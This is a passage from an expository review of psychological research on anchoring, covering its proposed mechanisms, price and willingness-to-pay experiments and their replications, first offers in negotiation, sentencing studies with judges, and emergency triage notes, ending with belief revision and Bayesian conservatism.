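Defenders could say that people settled on an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was still distorted, and remembered it. But then the object they compared with the anchor should have mattered, and the camera result suggests that it doesn't. Selective accessibility fits Bahník's result more easily, since facts about the Eiffel Tower could stay in mind while people answer questions about other objects. Adjustment also fits more easily, if people remembered the anchors.

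### Taking the anchor as a hint

People who are asked whether the Elbe is longer or shorter than 890 kilometres may assume that the number is close to the truth. But the numbers from Bahník's slot machine had a considerable effect on estimates even though they were visibly random.

Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, asked 144 Swedish students to answer general-knowledge questions, guess men's ages from photographs and estimate how many beads, nails or similar items were in a container. The anchors were 30 per cent above or below the true value. The researchers told some students that the anchors were random, told others that the anchors were an expert's answers, and told the rest nothing about the source.

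| Task | Average after low anchor (true value = 1) | Average after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.74 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Men's ages | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Items in a container | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The anchors' effect did not depend on where students thought the anchors came from. But students who thought they came from an expert gave slightly higher ages overall, which suggests that they had noticed the instruction. The container task is also hard to explain by selective accessibility, because people have no stored facts about how many nails are in a particular jar.

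Only about 48 students were told each story, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the much larger collection of results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* shows weaker anchoring with random numbers. People probably treat some anchors as hints, but this can't fully explain anchoring.

The table also shows much less anchoring for ages than for general knowledge. People can judge a man's age fairly precisely from his photograph, so only a narrow range of ages seems plausible. Lee and Morewedge (2021) tested whether imprecise knowledge, or "noise", makes anchoring stronger. People perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones, and anchors had more influence when the quantities were larger, for example when a display contained more dots. Noise amplified anchoring but did not create it by itself. Their account therefore explains why some estimates are easier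 to move than others, but it needs to be combined with another account of why estimates move towards the anchor at all.

### Time pressure

If people adjust step by step, stopping them early should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total.

| Task | Participants | Time limit | Anchoring | Effect of time pressure on anchoring |
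|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths | 180 | 2 minutes in total, or none | Yes | None detected |
| City distances on a visual scale | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Reversed | None detected |
| Number of letters in a grid, with two possible answers | 60 | 1 second each, or none | None detected | None detected |
| Three general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or none | Yes | None detected |

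In the river study, the average gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 kilometres with a time limit and 1,507 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was .02, with a margin of error from −.05 to .09. Röseler and colleagues concluded that the current version of the adjustment model is wrong.

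The studies are less decisive than the combined figure suggests. Two of them changed the answer format so that people could respond very quickly, and ordinary anchoring disappeared. These two studies show that anchoring depends on the answer format, but without an anchoring effect they can't show whether time pressure strengthens it. The letter study also fell short of its planned 100 participants. In the city study, people could click on the scale only during the last two seconds, whatever the time limit, so they may have felt equally rushed every time.

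The time limits may have been too long in the two remaining cases, the rivers and the general-knowledge questions. In the general-knowledge study, people saw the anchor for five seconds before the seven-second limit began. They took an average of 4.2 seconds to answer under time pressure and 9.9 seconds without it. According to the formula, a limit has no effect on someone who has already taken their last step, or who responds to the pressure by taking the same steps faster.

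Röseler and colleagues acknowledged that defenders of the model could always claim adjustment is faster than the shortest time limit tested. They thought this unlikely because people in other experiments had been able to report their steps one by one. But in one of those experiments people were told to adjust in one direction, and in the other they were negotiating a price, so neither shows how quickly people adjust without being asked. Röseler and colleagues still considered adjustment the most promising approach, provided the model lets people move towards the anchor as well as away from it.

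### When estimates move away from the anchor

The city study found the opposite of anchoring. Raising the anchor by 100 kilometres *lowered* the average estimate by about 56 kilometres. On average, people moved from the anchor past the true distance, ending 29 per cent further from the anchor than they should have. Psychologists call this repulsion, or a contrast effect.

The response format may be the reason, since an arrow marked the anchor on the line where people had to click. In 2022, Spicer and colleagues, who also highlighted the anchor on a visual scale, discussed how nearby values can push judgements away while distant values pull them closer. Röseler and colleagues then varied the response scale in another study to test whether a visual scale makes repulsion more likely, but the results were inconclusive.

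Researchers have long studied contrast effects in perception. A person who has just lifted a heavy weight, for example, may judge the next one to be lighter than it is. *Perceptual anchoring effects* (Garcia-Marques and Fernandes, 2023) reports that in older experiments, higher comparison values usually led to lower estimates, though less extreme values sometimes had the opposite effect. Later experiments found ordinary anchoring in perception too. When people had to match a length, weight or loudness by increasing a small starting value or reducing a large one, they stopped too close to where they started. This is some of the clearest evidence for insufficient adjustment, although the task itself requires people to adjust.

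Garcia-Marques and Fernandes showed people pictures in which a feature, such as a colour, made up between 20 and 80 per cent of the image. Participants said whether the percentage was above or below a supposedly random anchor, and then estimated it. The anchors shifted people's judgements up or down and changed how well they could tell one percentage from another. The researchers could separate these effects, which they couldn't have done with a single question, because each person judged seven percentages with each of seven anchors. The change in how well people told percentages apart suggests that anchors can interfere with how people take in a quantity as well as how they report it.

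Both effects were already present when people compared the picture with the anchor. Grau and Bohner, like Jacowitz and Kahneman before them, found a similarly early shift with general-knowledge questions. When they set anchors one standard deviation from the average unanchored estimate, 27 per cent of answers were more extreme than the anchor, compared with an expected 16 per cent. These early shifts can't be explained by a process that begins only when people make a numerical estimate.

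Grau and Bohner went further and argued that people recall facts that fit their own answer to the comparison question, rather than facts that fit the anchor. They found very strong anchoring among people whose answers were more extreme than the anchor and, on average, none among the rest. But people who say a river is longer than a high anchor must then give a higher estimate than people who say it is shorter than a low one, and they may have believed it was longer before they saw any anchor. Sorting people by their answers loses the benefit of assigning the anchors at random, so this pattern is weak evidence about the cause.

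### Mental load and eye movements

Schley and Weingarten's preregistered experiment with 1,968 people gives adjustment more support. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that anchoring was stronger when people were under mental load and when anchors were more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative, when people had help resisting the bias, and when they felt they knew more about the subject. The paper concludes that adjustment and noise fit this pattern better than selective accessibility does.

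The finding that mental load affects anchoring conflicts with smaller studies. Langeborg and Eriksson had students remember eight consonants while they answered half the questions, and anchoring was no stronger on those questions. The replications of Epley and Gilovich's work found no effect of load either. The new experiment is larger than both put together, so it should count for more, but given the disagreement, the effect may depend on the type of load or question.

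Simmons and colleagues predicted that incentives would increase adjustment among people who know which way to move. This could be true even if incentives and directional information each have little or no effect on average, as in this experiment.

Adjustment and selective accessibility might also operate at once. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, looked for signs of each in people's eyes. They expected adjustment to take effort, which tends to enlarge the pupils and reduce blinking. They expected selective accessibility to speed up people's search for information.

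In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, 97 students estimated prices and quantities and answered general-knowledge questions. When they estimated prices or quantities after an anchor, their eyes moved more often and they spent less time on the relevant parts of the screen. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign of selective accessibility, but the experiment did not establish that the students were looking for information that fitted the anchor. Those with an anchor had already answered a comparison question about the same item, so they may have needed less time to study it. The evidence that anchors increased effort was also weak. Students' pupils were larger after an anchor only when they estimated prices, and that difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .086).

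The second experiment, with 31 students, varied how far the anchors were from typical answers. More distant anchors led to slower responses, larger pupils and lower confidence. This fits the idea that people adjust from the anchor and had further to go, though a strange number might also make people hesitate because it is surprising. The two experiments are consistent with a mixture of mechanisms but don't show that both are at work.

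### What would reconcile the results

The findings on mental load and time pressure conflict only if we assume that both cut adjustment short. Remembering a string of letters might instead make people's knowledge less precise while they answer, so that a wider range of values seems plausible. They would then stop closer to the anchor even with unlimited time. A time limit of several seconds might not affect that precision and might still let them finish adjusting.

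Researchers could check this explanation by giving people a mental load without an anchor. If it is right, their estimates should become more scattered, and they should give a wider range when asked for the lowest and highest plausible values. To test time pressure properly, researchers would need much shorter time limits in a format where ordinary anchoring occurs. People could say their estimates aloud, since a second or two is too short to type a four-digit number.

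The dispute over selective accessibility may be resolved if anchoring has more than one cause. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, noted growing evidence that several processes can produce it, sometimes at the same time. A theory with several processes can explain almost any result afterwards, so researchers must specify in advance which process applies where. Strack and Mussweiler's original division between implausible and plausible anchors does this. After a question about whether Gandhi died before or after 140, people know which way to adjust, so paying them for accuracy should move their estimates further from the anchor, and they should not recall more facts about old age. After a question about 80, payment should change estimates little on average, but such facts should come to mind more easily. If people responded to both anchors in the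 same way, the division would be wrong.

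## Social Security numbers and prices: anchoring what people will pay

People can look up the correct length of a river, but the most someone would pay for a box of chocolates depends on their own preferences. Economists usually assume that people know roughly what goods are worth to them. If so, an irrelevant number should not change what they are willing to pay.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested anchoring with 55 MBA students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They showed the students six products, with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. The students wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number, a US government identification number, and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay for each one.

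Some of these answers led to real purchases. The experimenters drew a price at random and sold the student the product at that price if the student's stated maximum was at least as high. Students had no reason to overstate or understate their maximum, because it determined only whether they bought the product, not how much they paid.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers | Correlation between number and offer |
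|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | .42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | .52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | .33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | .33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | .32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | .42 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the averages are imprecise, but all six correlations were statistically significant. The students also agreed about which products were better. More than 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one.

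### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The overall level of people's prices is arbitrary, but the differences between prices are sensible.

They suggested that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Since $25 falls within both ranges, she could say yes or no to either bottle. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, she will also say yes to the rare one and then price both at $25 or more. Her later answers are consistent with her first, but she could easily have said no to begin with.

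The students might have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products. In five further experiments, Ariely and colleagues therefore used annoying sounds, which people could sample beforehand and which have no market price. In one, 132 people heard a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. Some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, people asked for 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although people kept hearing the sound.

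Another experiment, with 90 students and longer sounds, showed how much the first price matters. Students wanted an average of $5.16 for 600 seconds of noise if they priced it first, but $7.15 if they had already priced two shorter sounds. For 100 seconds, they wanted $3.78 if they priced it first and $2.01 if they priced it last. Their first prices depended little on the length of the sound, much as separate groups would pay similar amounts to save very different numbers of birds. Once they had named a price, they adjusted later prices strongly for length.

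The effect also persisted under competition. When people in small groups bid against each other to be paid for listening, the average payment per sound was 8 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in groups with a $1 anchor. Bids became more similar within each group, but the difference between the 10-cent and $1 groups remained.

These findings trouble economists, who often treat people's choices as evidence of what makes them better off. If someone pays $20 for wine, economists usually infer that it is worth at least $20 to that person. They add up such values to estimate how much people would gain from a new park or lose from a tax. But people whose prices are consistent with one another but arbitrary in overall level will still buy less when a price rises and pay more for better quality, so their behaviour can look as if it comes from stable preferences. Economists cannot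 tell from those responses whether the overall level reflects what the goods are worth to them.

When students ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their rankings did not depend on the anchor. This fits the idea of scale distortion, in which a number changes how people express a judgement but not the judgement itself. However, the anchor also affected choices that did not involve money. In the last experiment, people chose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds.

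### Weaker results in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product study at the University of California, Los Angeles, with similar products but with a computer generating each student's number. (WTP is willingness to pay, and WTA is the lowest payment a person will accept.) In the willingness-to-pay experiment, which had usable data from 78 participants, students with numbers from 80 to 99 offered an average of $28.31 for a keyboard, while those with numbers from 0 to 19 offered $30.70. The students with high numbers offered less for five of the six products.

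In another experiment, 79 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each product. The correlations between these prices and the students' random numbers ranged from −.11 to .21, and only one was significant. A third experiment, which left out the explanation of why honest prices were best, gave similar results. In a fourth, 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of winning $100, and no correlation was higher than .08.

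Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring was real but small. They pointed out that in the first selling experiment, students with the highest numbers asked for more for all six products than students with the lowest. This is weak support, because the same students priced all six products and the buying experiment mostly showed the opposite pattern. But the experiments could not rule out a small effect. With 78 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about .22, so a result near zero is compatible with a true correlation of .2, though hardly with one of .5.

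The source of the number may also matter. Fudenberg and his colleagues avoided Social Security numbers because some students in a pilot study worried about privacy. They cited an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson in which a third of participants thought an anchor based on their Social Security number was informative. If the MBA students thought so too, the original experiment did not purely test the effect of a meaningless number.

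### How likely is a surprising result to be true?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first annoying-sounds experiment. People asked for about 29 per cent more after the 50-cent anchor than after the 10-cent one. This difference was roughly half the original and not statistically significant (*p* = .25).

They also made a general argument for caution about first results. The chance that a positive result is false depends on more than the significance level, which is usually 5 per cent. It also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, how likely the study was to detect a real effect (its power), and how many researchers were testing the same idea. For a single study:

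probability that a positive result is true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × significance level)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the prior is 10 per cent. With 80 per cent power, they will detect 80 of the true ones. They will also get positive results for 5 per cent of the 900 false ones, which is 45. Only 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64 per cent, are true.

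If ten teams test each hypothesis and the first positive result becomes famous, almost all 100 true hypotheses will produce a famous result, but so will about 361 of the false ones. The probability that a famous result is true then falls to 22 per cent. Replication can raise it again. If one new team repeats the 125 positive studies from the first example, it should confirm 64 of the true results and two or three of the false ones, so about 97 per cent of the results that pass both tests will be true.

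This argument gives a good reason to repeat a surprising experiment, but it does not show that coherent arbitrariness was a false positive. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) objected that the original article reported several studies, with *p*-values below .01 in four and below .02 in a fifth. Selective reporting of false positives would rarely produce such a set, because it tends to leave many results just below .05.

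They also argued that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Its effect was a *d* of 0.26, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error reached 0.64. Nearly half the prices people named were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. Simonsohn also found the effect when he repeated the Social Security experiment with his own students, using hypothetical purchases such as a ticket to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld.

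The replication is evidence against an effect as large as 0.94, but the original estimate was also imprecise. With about 44 people in each group, its margin of error ran from roughly 0.5 to 1.4. A true effect of 0.5 or 0.6 would be compatible with both experiments.

### The average across 53 studies

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how anchors affect the prices at which people will buy or sell. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was .27, with a margin of error from .19 to .34. They called this a moderate effect, smaller than those in the early studies. The size of the effect also depended on the kind of anchor.

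| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openly random, such as digits from a Social Security number | 23 | .21 |
| A fixed number given without explanation | 20 | .28 |
| A number with some relevance, such as the price another buyer paid | 10 | .42 |

Even with a correlation of .21, offers can differ noticeably when the anchors are far apart. If the relationship is linear and the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 99, raising a person's number from 10 to 90 should raise their offer by a little over half a standard deviation.

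It is unclear whether real stakes reduce the effect. The average correlation was .31 in studies with hypothetical prices and .16 in those where every participant made at least one decision with real stakes, but Li and colleagues found no reliable difference after controlling for other features of the studies. Small studies with small effects also seemed to be missing from the collection. A statistical test did not confirm this, but they acknowledged that the true average might be lower.

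The results support a weaker version of the original claim. Irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, so people do not have fixed prices in mind beforehand. However, a random number does not typically triple the amount they will pay.

### First offers in negotiation

The anchors with some relevance had about twice the average correlation of the random ones. Part of this difference may be sensible learning. Someone who doesn't know what a used car is worth should probably raise their estimate if the seller asks for $9,000, because the seller knows more about the car. The buyer makes an error only if they adjust their estimate more than the information justifies, and comparing high and low offers cannot show whether they did.

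*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer got better deals than those who waited (*g* = 0.42), and ambitious first offers led to better deals than moderate ones (*g* = 1.14). The correlation between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement was .62.

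Not all of these effects are anchoring in the sense of a biased estimate. A buyer may take a high offer as a sign that the seller is confident or has other buyers. A buyer who knows exactly what an item is worth can also still pay more because the seller refuses to go lower. When negotiators choose their own offers, a seller with a good alternative may both start high and hold out for a high price, so opening offers and final prices would be correlated even if the opening offer had no influence.

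Ambitious offers also led to fewer agreements (*g* = −0.42) and left the people who received them less satisfied (*g* = −0.40). Studies that look only at completed deals miss the drop in agreements. Suppose a seller who starts high gets $110 in 80 per cent of negotiations, and one who starts moderately gets $100 in 95 per cent. If an unsold item is worth nothing to either seller, the high starter averages $88 per negotiation and the moderate one $95.

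Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people in total and reproduced both the benefits and the drawbacks. In their analysis, the effect on counteroffers was associated with recalling facts that fitted the offer, while failed negotiations and dissatisfaction were associated with anger. The effects were smaller when the negotiation covered issues besides price.

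### Numbers in the background

Someone who is asked whether they would pay the last two digits of their Social Security number for a bottle of wine has to consider that number as a possible price. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, made the stronger claim that a number can influence estimates merely by being present, even if nobody asks people to think about it. On this view, people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

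Later studies have not supported the claim that incidental numbers anchor people's estimates. If they did, anchoring would be almost impossible to avoid, because people see irrelevant numbers all the time. Many Labs 2 repeated one of the experiments, on sales estimates, and according to FORRT found an effect of *d* = 0.04 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09). The original effect was 0.30. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, used the same method in three studies of price estimates and found no significant effect of incidental numbers. They did find strong anchoring when people first compared the price with the number, so careless participants or unsuitable questions are unlikely to explain the null result. They concluded that people have to think explicitly about an anchor for it to work.

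A 2006 study reported that subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice, influenced price estimates when people were under time pressure, but Röseler and colleagues note that a later study could not replicate this.

Replication Index found signs of publication bias in research on incidental and subliminal anchors. It also describes an analysis of 1,477 car sales that found a small but significant effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The number in those sales was in plain view and had some connection to the bid, unlike the number in a restaurant's name.

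## Judges' dice and a triage note: first information in professional judgement

Most participants in the experiments on prices and river lengths had no special knowledge of the subject. A sentencing judge has legal training, written guidelines and a strong reason to get the sentence right, so an irrelevant number ought to have less influence. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this with German lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

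### Rolling dice for a sentence

In the best-known of their four experiments, 52 junior lawyers read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote it on their own questionnaire, so it was obvious that the number had nothing to do with the case. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine months on probation. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

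In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich (2006) reported that the sentences ranged from 1 to 12 months and were longer after the higher roll. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gave the averages as 8 months after a nine and 5 months after a three, so the averages were half as far apart as the anchors.

Kahneman also described the participants as judges with more than 15 years' experience, but Englich calls them junior lawyers who had only begun to deal with criminal cases in court. Judges with that much experience took part in an earlier experiment about a rape case, which Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect*. A computer science student played the prosecutor, and the judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months rather than 12. Only 16 judges took part, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

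The closest test of experienced professionals with a random number was a companion to the dice experiment. In it, 39 practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years in the profession read that the prosecutor's demand was random. The effect was about as large as with the dice (*d* = 0.71, compared with 0.80).

The dice study had only 52 participants, so its result has a margin of error from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. It had no group without an anchor, so it is unclear whether the high roll lengthened sentences, the low roll shortened them, or both. When asked afterwards, 79 per cent of participants said the dice were irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggested that some of the others meant that the number had influenced them, not that it should have.

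The participants also sentenced a fictitious defendant from a short file, and judges do not roll dice in real courts. Englich accepted this and used more realistic anchors in other experiments. In one, a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given number, either one year or three. In another, a spectator shouted a sentence from the public seats. Both kinds of anchor influenced sentences. But *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) points out that the effect can disappear when participants do not have to say whether the demand is too high or too low, and real judges do not have to answer that question about a spectator's demand.

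### Combining the legal experiments

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and others compared a high anchor with a low one. The table gives the average *d* for each design.

| Comparison | All participants | After correction for publication bias | Lay people | Professionals |
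|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The correction added 14 apparently missing results to each set. The other signs of publication bias were weaker. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the few unpublished results were no smaller on average than the published ones. Even the corrected effects are moderate, so the general finding holds even if there was publication bias.

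Professionals were slightly less susceptible than lay people in both designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, because the professional group included 244 law students and most studies tested only one of the two groups, so the cases and anchors differed too. Englich found that experts in criminal law felt more certain of their sentences than other lawyers did, although the anchor influenced both groups about equally.

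Many legal anchors, like first offers in a negotiation, carry some information. A plaintiff who asks for more money may have worse injuries. Such anchors had some of the largest effects (*d* = 0.82 against no anchor). But irrelevant or inadmissible numbers also had an effect (*d* = 0.52 against no anchor and 0.72 between high and low anchors).

An American experiment from 2000 tested information that was more relevant than a roll of the dice but less relevant than a triage note. Federal magistrate judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and set the damages. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the request, yet they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not seen it. The request showed that the defendant thought the claim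 was small, but it had so little merit that it should hardly have lowered the average award by $367,000.

### Does the first demand win?

In a German criminal trial, the prosecution demands a sentence first and the defence replies. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2005 that defence lawyers in an experiment recommended longer sentences after a prosecutor asked for 34 months than after one asked for 12. None of these lawyers said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. When other lawyers then acted as judges, much of the prosecutor's influence on their sentences came through the defence's recommendation. Englich suggested that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke first.

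Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the order directly in a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students. The students read a detailed manslaughter file with demands from both sides and chose a prison sentence. The table gives the average sentences in months.

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
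| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands influenced the students' sentences, but the order of the demands made no difference. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 14 months to the sentence, and lowering the defence's demand by 48 months took off about 17. Sentences also varied more when the demands were further apart. If every student had started from the midpoint, the distance between the demands should not have affected this variation, so Imhoff and Nickolaus concluded that some students had followed the prosecution and others the defence.

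This is good evidence against a large disadvantage for whoever speaks second, at least when the second speaker's demand is fixed. It does not show whether the prosecutor's number influences what the defence asks for. The students could also turn back to the earlier page, which may have weakened any effect of order, though real judges can also look back at their notes. Both demands came from legal experts, so following them may have been sensible.

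### Revising a belief step by step

A judge who hears one demand and then another is revising an estimate as information arrives. Psychologists had studied this problem more generally, with beliefs that change as each piece of evidence comes in. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which the current belief acts as an anchor and each new piece of evidence adjusts it:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

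When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, its value runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the reference point. The weight depends on how far the belief can still move. In the simplest version, the weight equals 1 minus the old belief for favourable evidence, and the old belief for unfavourable evidence. A strongly held belief therefore loses more from the same objection than a weak one.

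Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a certain disease. One test result favours the disease, with a value of 0.5, and another counts against it, with a value of −0.5. For Bayes's rule, suppose the first result is three times as likely if the patient has the disease, and the second three times as likely if the patient does not. The two methods then agree about the first result but not the second.

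| Method and order | Start | After one result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, favourable result first | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Belief adjustment, unfavourable result first | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Bayes's rule, favourable result first | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Bayes's rule, unfavourable result first | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by 3 and by one-third, which gives the same answer in either order. In the belief-adjustment model, the later result has more effect. If the favourable result comes first, it adds 25 points and raises the estimate to 75 per cent. The unfavourable result then removes half of that, or 37.5 points.

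Order makes no difference in this version of the model if all the evidence points the same way. Two favourable results, with values of 0.5 and 0.2, raise the doctor's estimate from 50 per cent to 80 per cent whichever comes first.

The first piece of evidence can also have more influence than later evidence if people pay less attention as they go on. If the doctor gives the second result only half its usual weight, the final belief is about 56 per cent when the favourable result comes first and 44 per cent when it comes second. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this pattern in long series, where people tire or become less sensitive to new evidence, and in short, simple series where people give only one answer at the end. They expected the last item to have more influence when people update their answer after each item in a short series.

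A formula that can favour either the first or the last item would explain little if researchers chose the weights after seeing the results. Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions about when each pattern should appear are therefore the part worth testing. Bayes's rule also allows order to matter in one case, when someone has deliberately put the most important fact first, because its position is then evidence.

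### A note before the doctor arrives

Patients in an emergency department usually see a triage nurse before a doctor, and the nurse records the reason for the visit. In 2023, Dan Ly, Paul Shekelle and Zirui Song used these notes to study anchoring in real medical decisions. They examined records from 108,019 patients with heart failure who came to US veterans' hospitals with shortness of breath between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung.

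Heart failure appeared in the triage note for 4.1 per cent of these patients. Ly and his colleagues compared that group with the rest, adjusting for other recorded differences.

| Outcome | Average for all patients | Difference when the note mentioned heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 13.2% | −4.6 percentage points |
| Time until that test | 76 minutes | +15.5 minutes |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 71.4% | +6.9 percentage points |
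| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.23% | −0.15 percentage points |
| Clot diagnosed there or in the next 30 days | 1.1% | +0.06 percentage points (not significant) |

Doctors tested for a clot about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure. Two facts support calling this anchoring. All the patients already had heart failure on their records, so the note only drew attention to an old diagnosis. And over the following month, doctors found clots about as often in both groups. If the mention of heart failure had been a good sign that a patient did not have a clot, the patients whose notes mentioned it should have had fewer.

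The doctors' response to the note can also be defended. A nurse may write "heart failure" because the patient has swollen legs, has gained weight, or recognises the feeling from previous attacks. These would be good reasons to suspect a clot less, and hospital records do not capture all of them. The margin of error for the 30-day difference runs from −0.23 to +0.36 percentage points, so clots could have been about a fifth less common when the note mentioned heart failure. Doctors may also have ordered the blood test for heart failure first and looked for a clot only when the result did not explain the symptoms, which would account for some of the delay. Scans for clots also have drawbacks, including radiation.

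Anchoring seems the more likely explanation for at least part of the difference, since a one-third reduction in testing is large compared with any plausible difference in risk. But nobody assigned the notes at random, so the study can't establish the cause as an experiment could. The number of missed diagnoses is also small, and a difference of 0.15 percentage points among some 4,400 patients is about seven people.

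### Too little revision, or too much?

A doctor who keeps to the first diagnosis revises too little. The American psychologist Ward Edwards, who had studied at his Michigan laboratory whether people are good intuitive statisticians, thought in the 1960s that people generally revise their beliefs too little, a tendency he called conservatism.

In his standard demonstration, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so four pairs cancel out and four reds remain:

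odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is therefore about 97 per cent. Most people answer between 70 and 80 per cent. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to revise their opinion as much as they should after one.

A few years later, Kahneman and Tversky reported a seemingly opposite result. People who read a flimsy sketch of Tom W. made judgements far from the base rates, when they should have stayed close to them.

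The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler offered a way to reconcile the two findings. They proposed that people usually know which way new evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, and so respond to all evidence as if it were closer to average strength. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent and treats a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as 1.4, and one of 30 as 6. The weak evidence should move them to 52 per cent but moves them to 58, while the strong evidence should move them to 97 per cent but moves them only to 86. Augenblick and his colleagues found that people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence in abstract experiments, in a more realistic one, and in betting and financial markets.

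This fits the chips, which are strong evidence, and Tom W.'s sketch, which the participants considered weak. It does not fit the engineer-and-lawyer problem, where the useless sketch of Dick gave people nothing to overreact to, yet they still disregarded the base rate. Underweighting the base rate is therefore a separate error from overweighting the evidence.

The two errors are easy to confuse because both can leave a person too close to what the evidence suggests. Researchers separate them by estimating an exponent for each part of Bayes's rule:

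judged odds = (odds before the evidence)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Bayes's rule sets both exponents to 1. A low *a* means that people underuse the base rate, and a low *b* is Edwards's conservatism. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a symptom is three times as common among those who have it. A patient with the symptom has a 25 per cent chance of having the disease, but someone with both exponents at 0.5 would say 37 per cent. They respond too little to the symptom but still overestimate the chance of disease, because underusing the base rate has a larger effect here. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of such experiments found that people typically make both errors.

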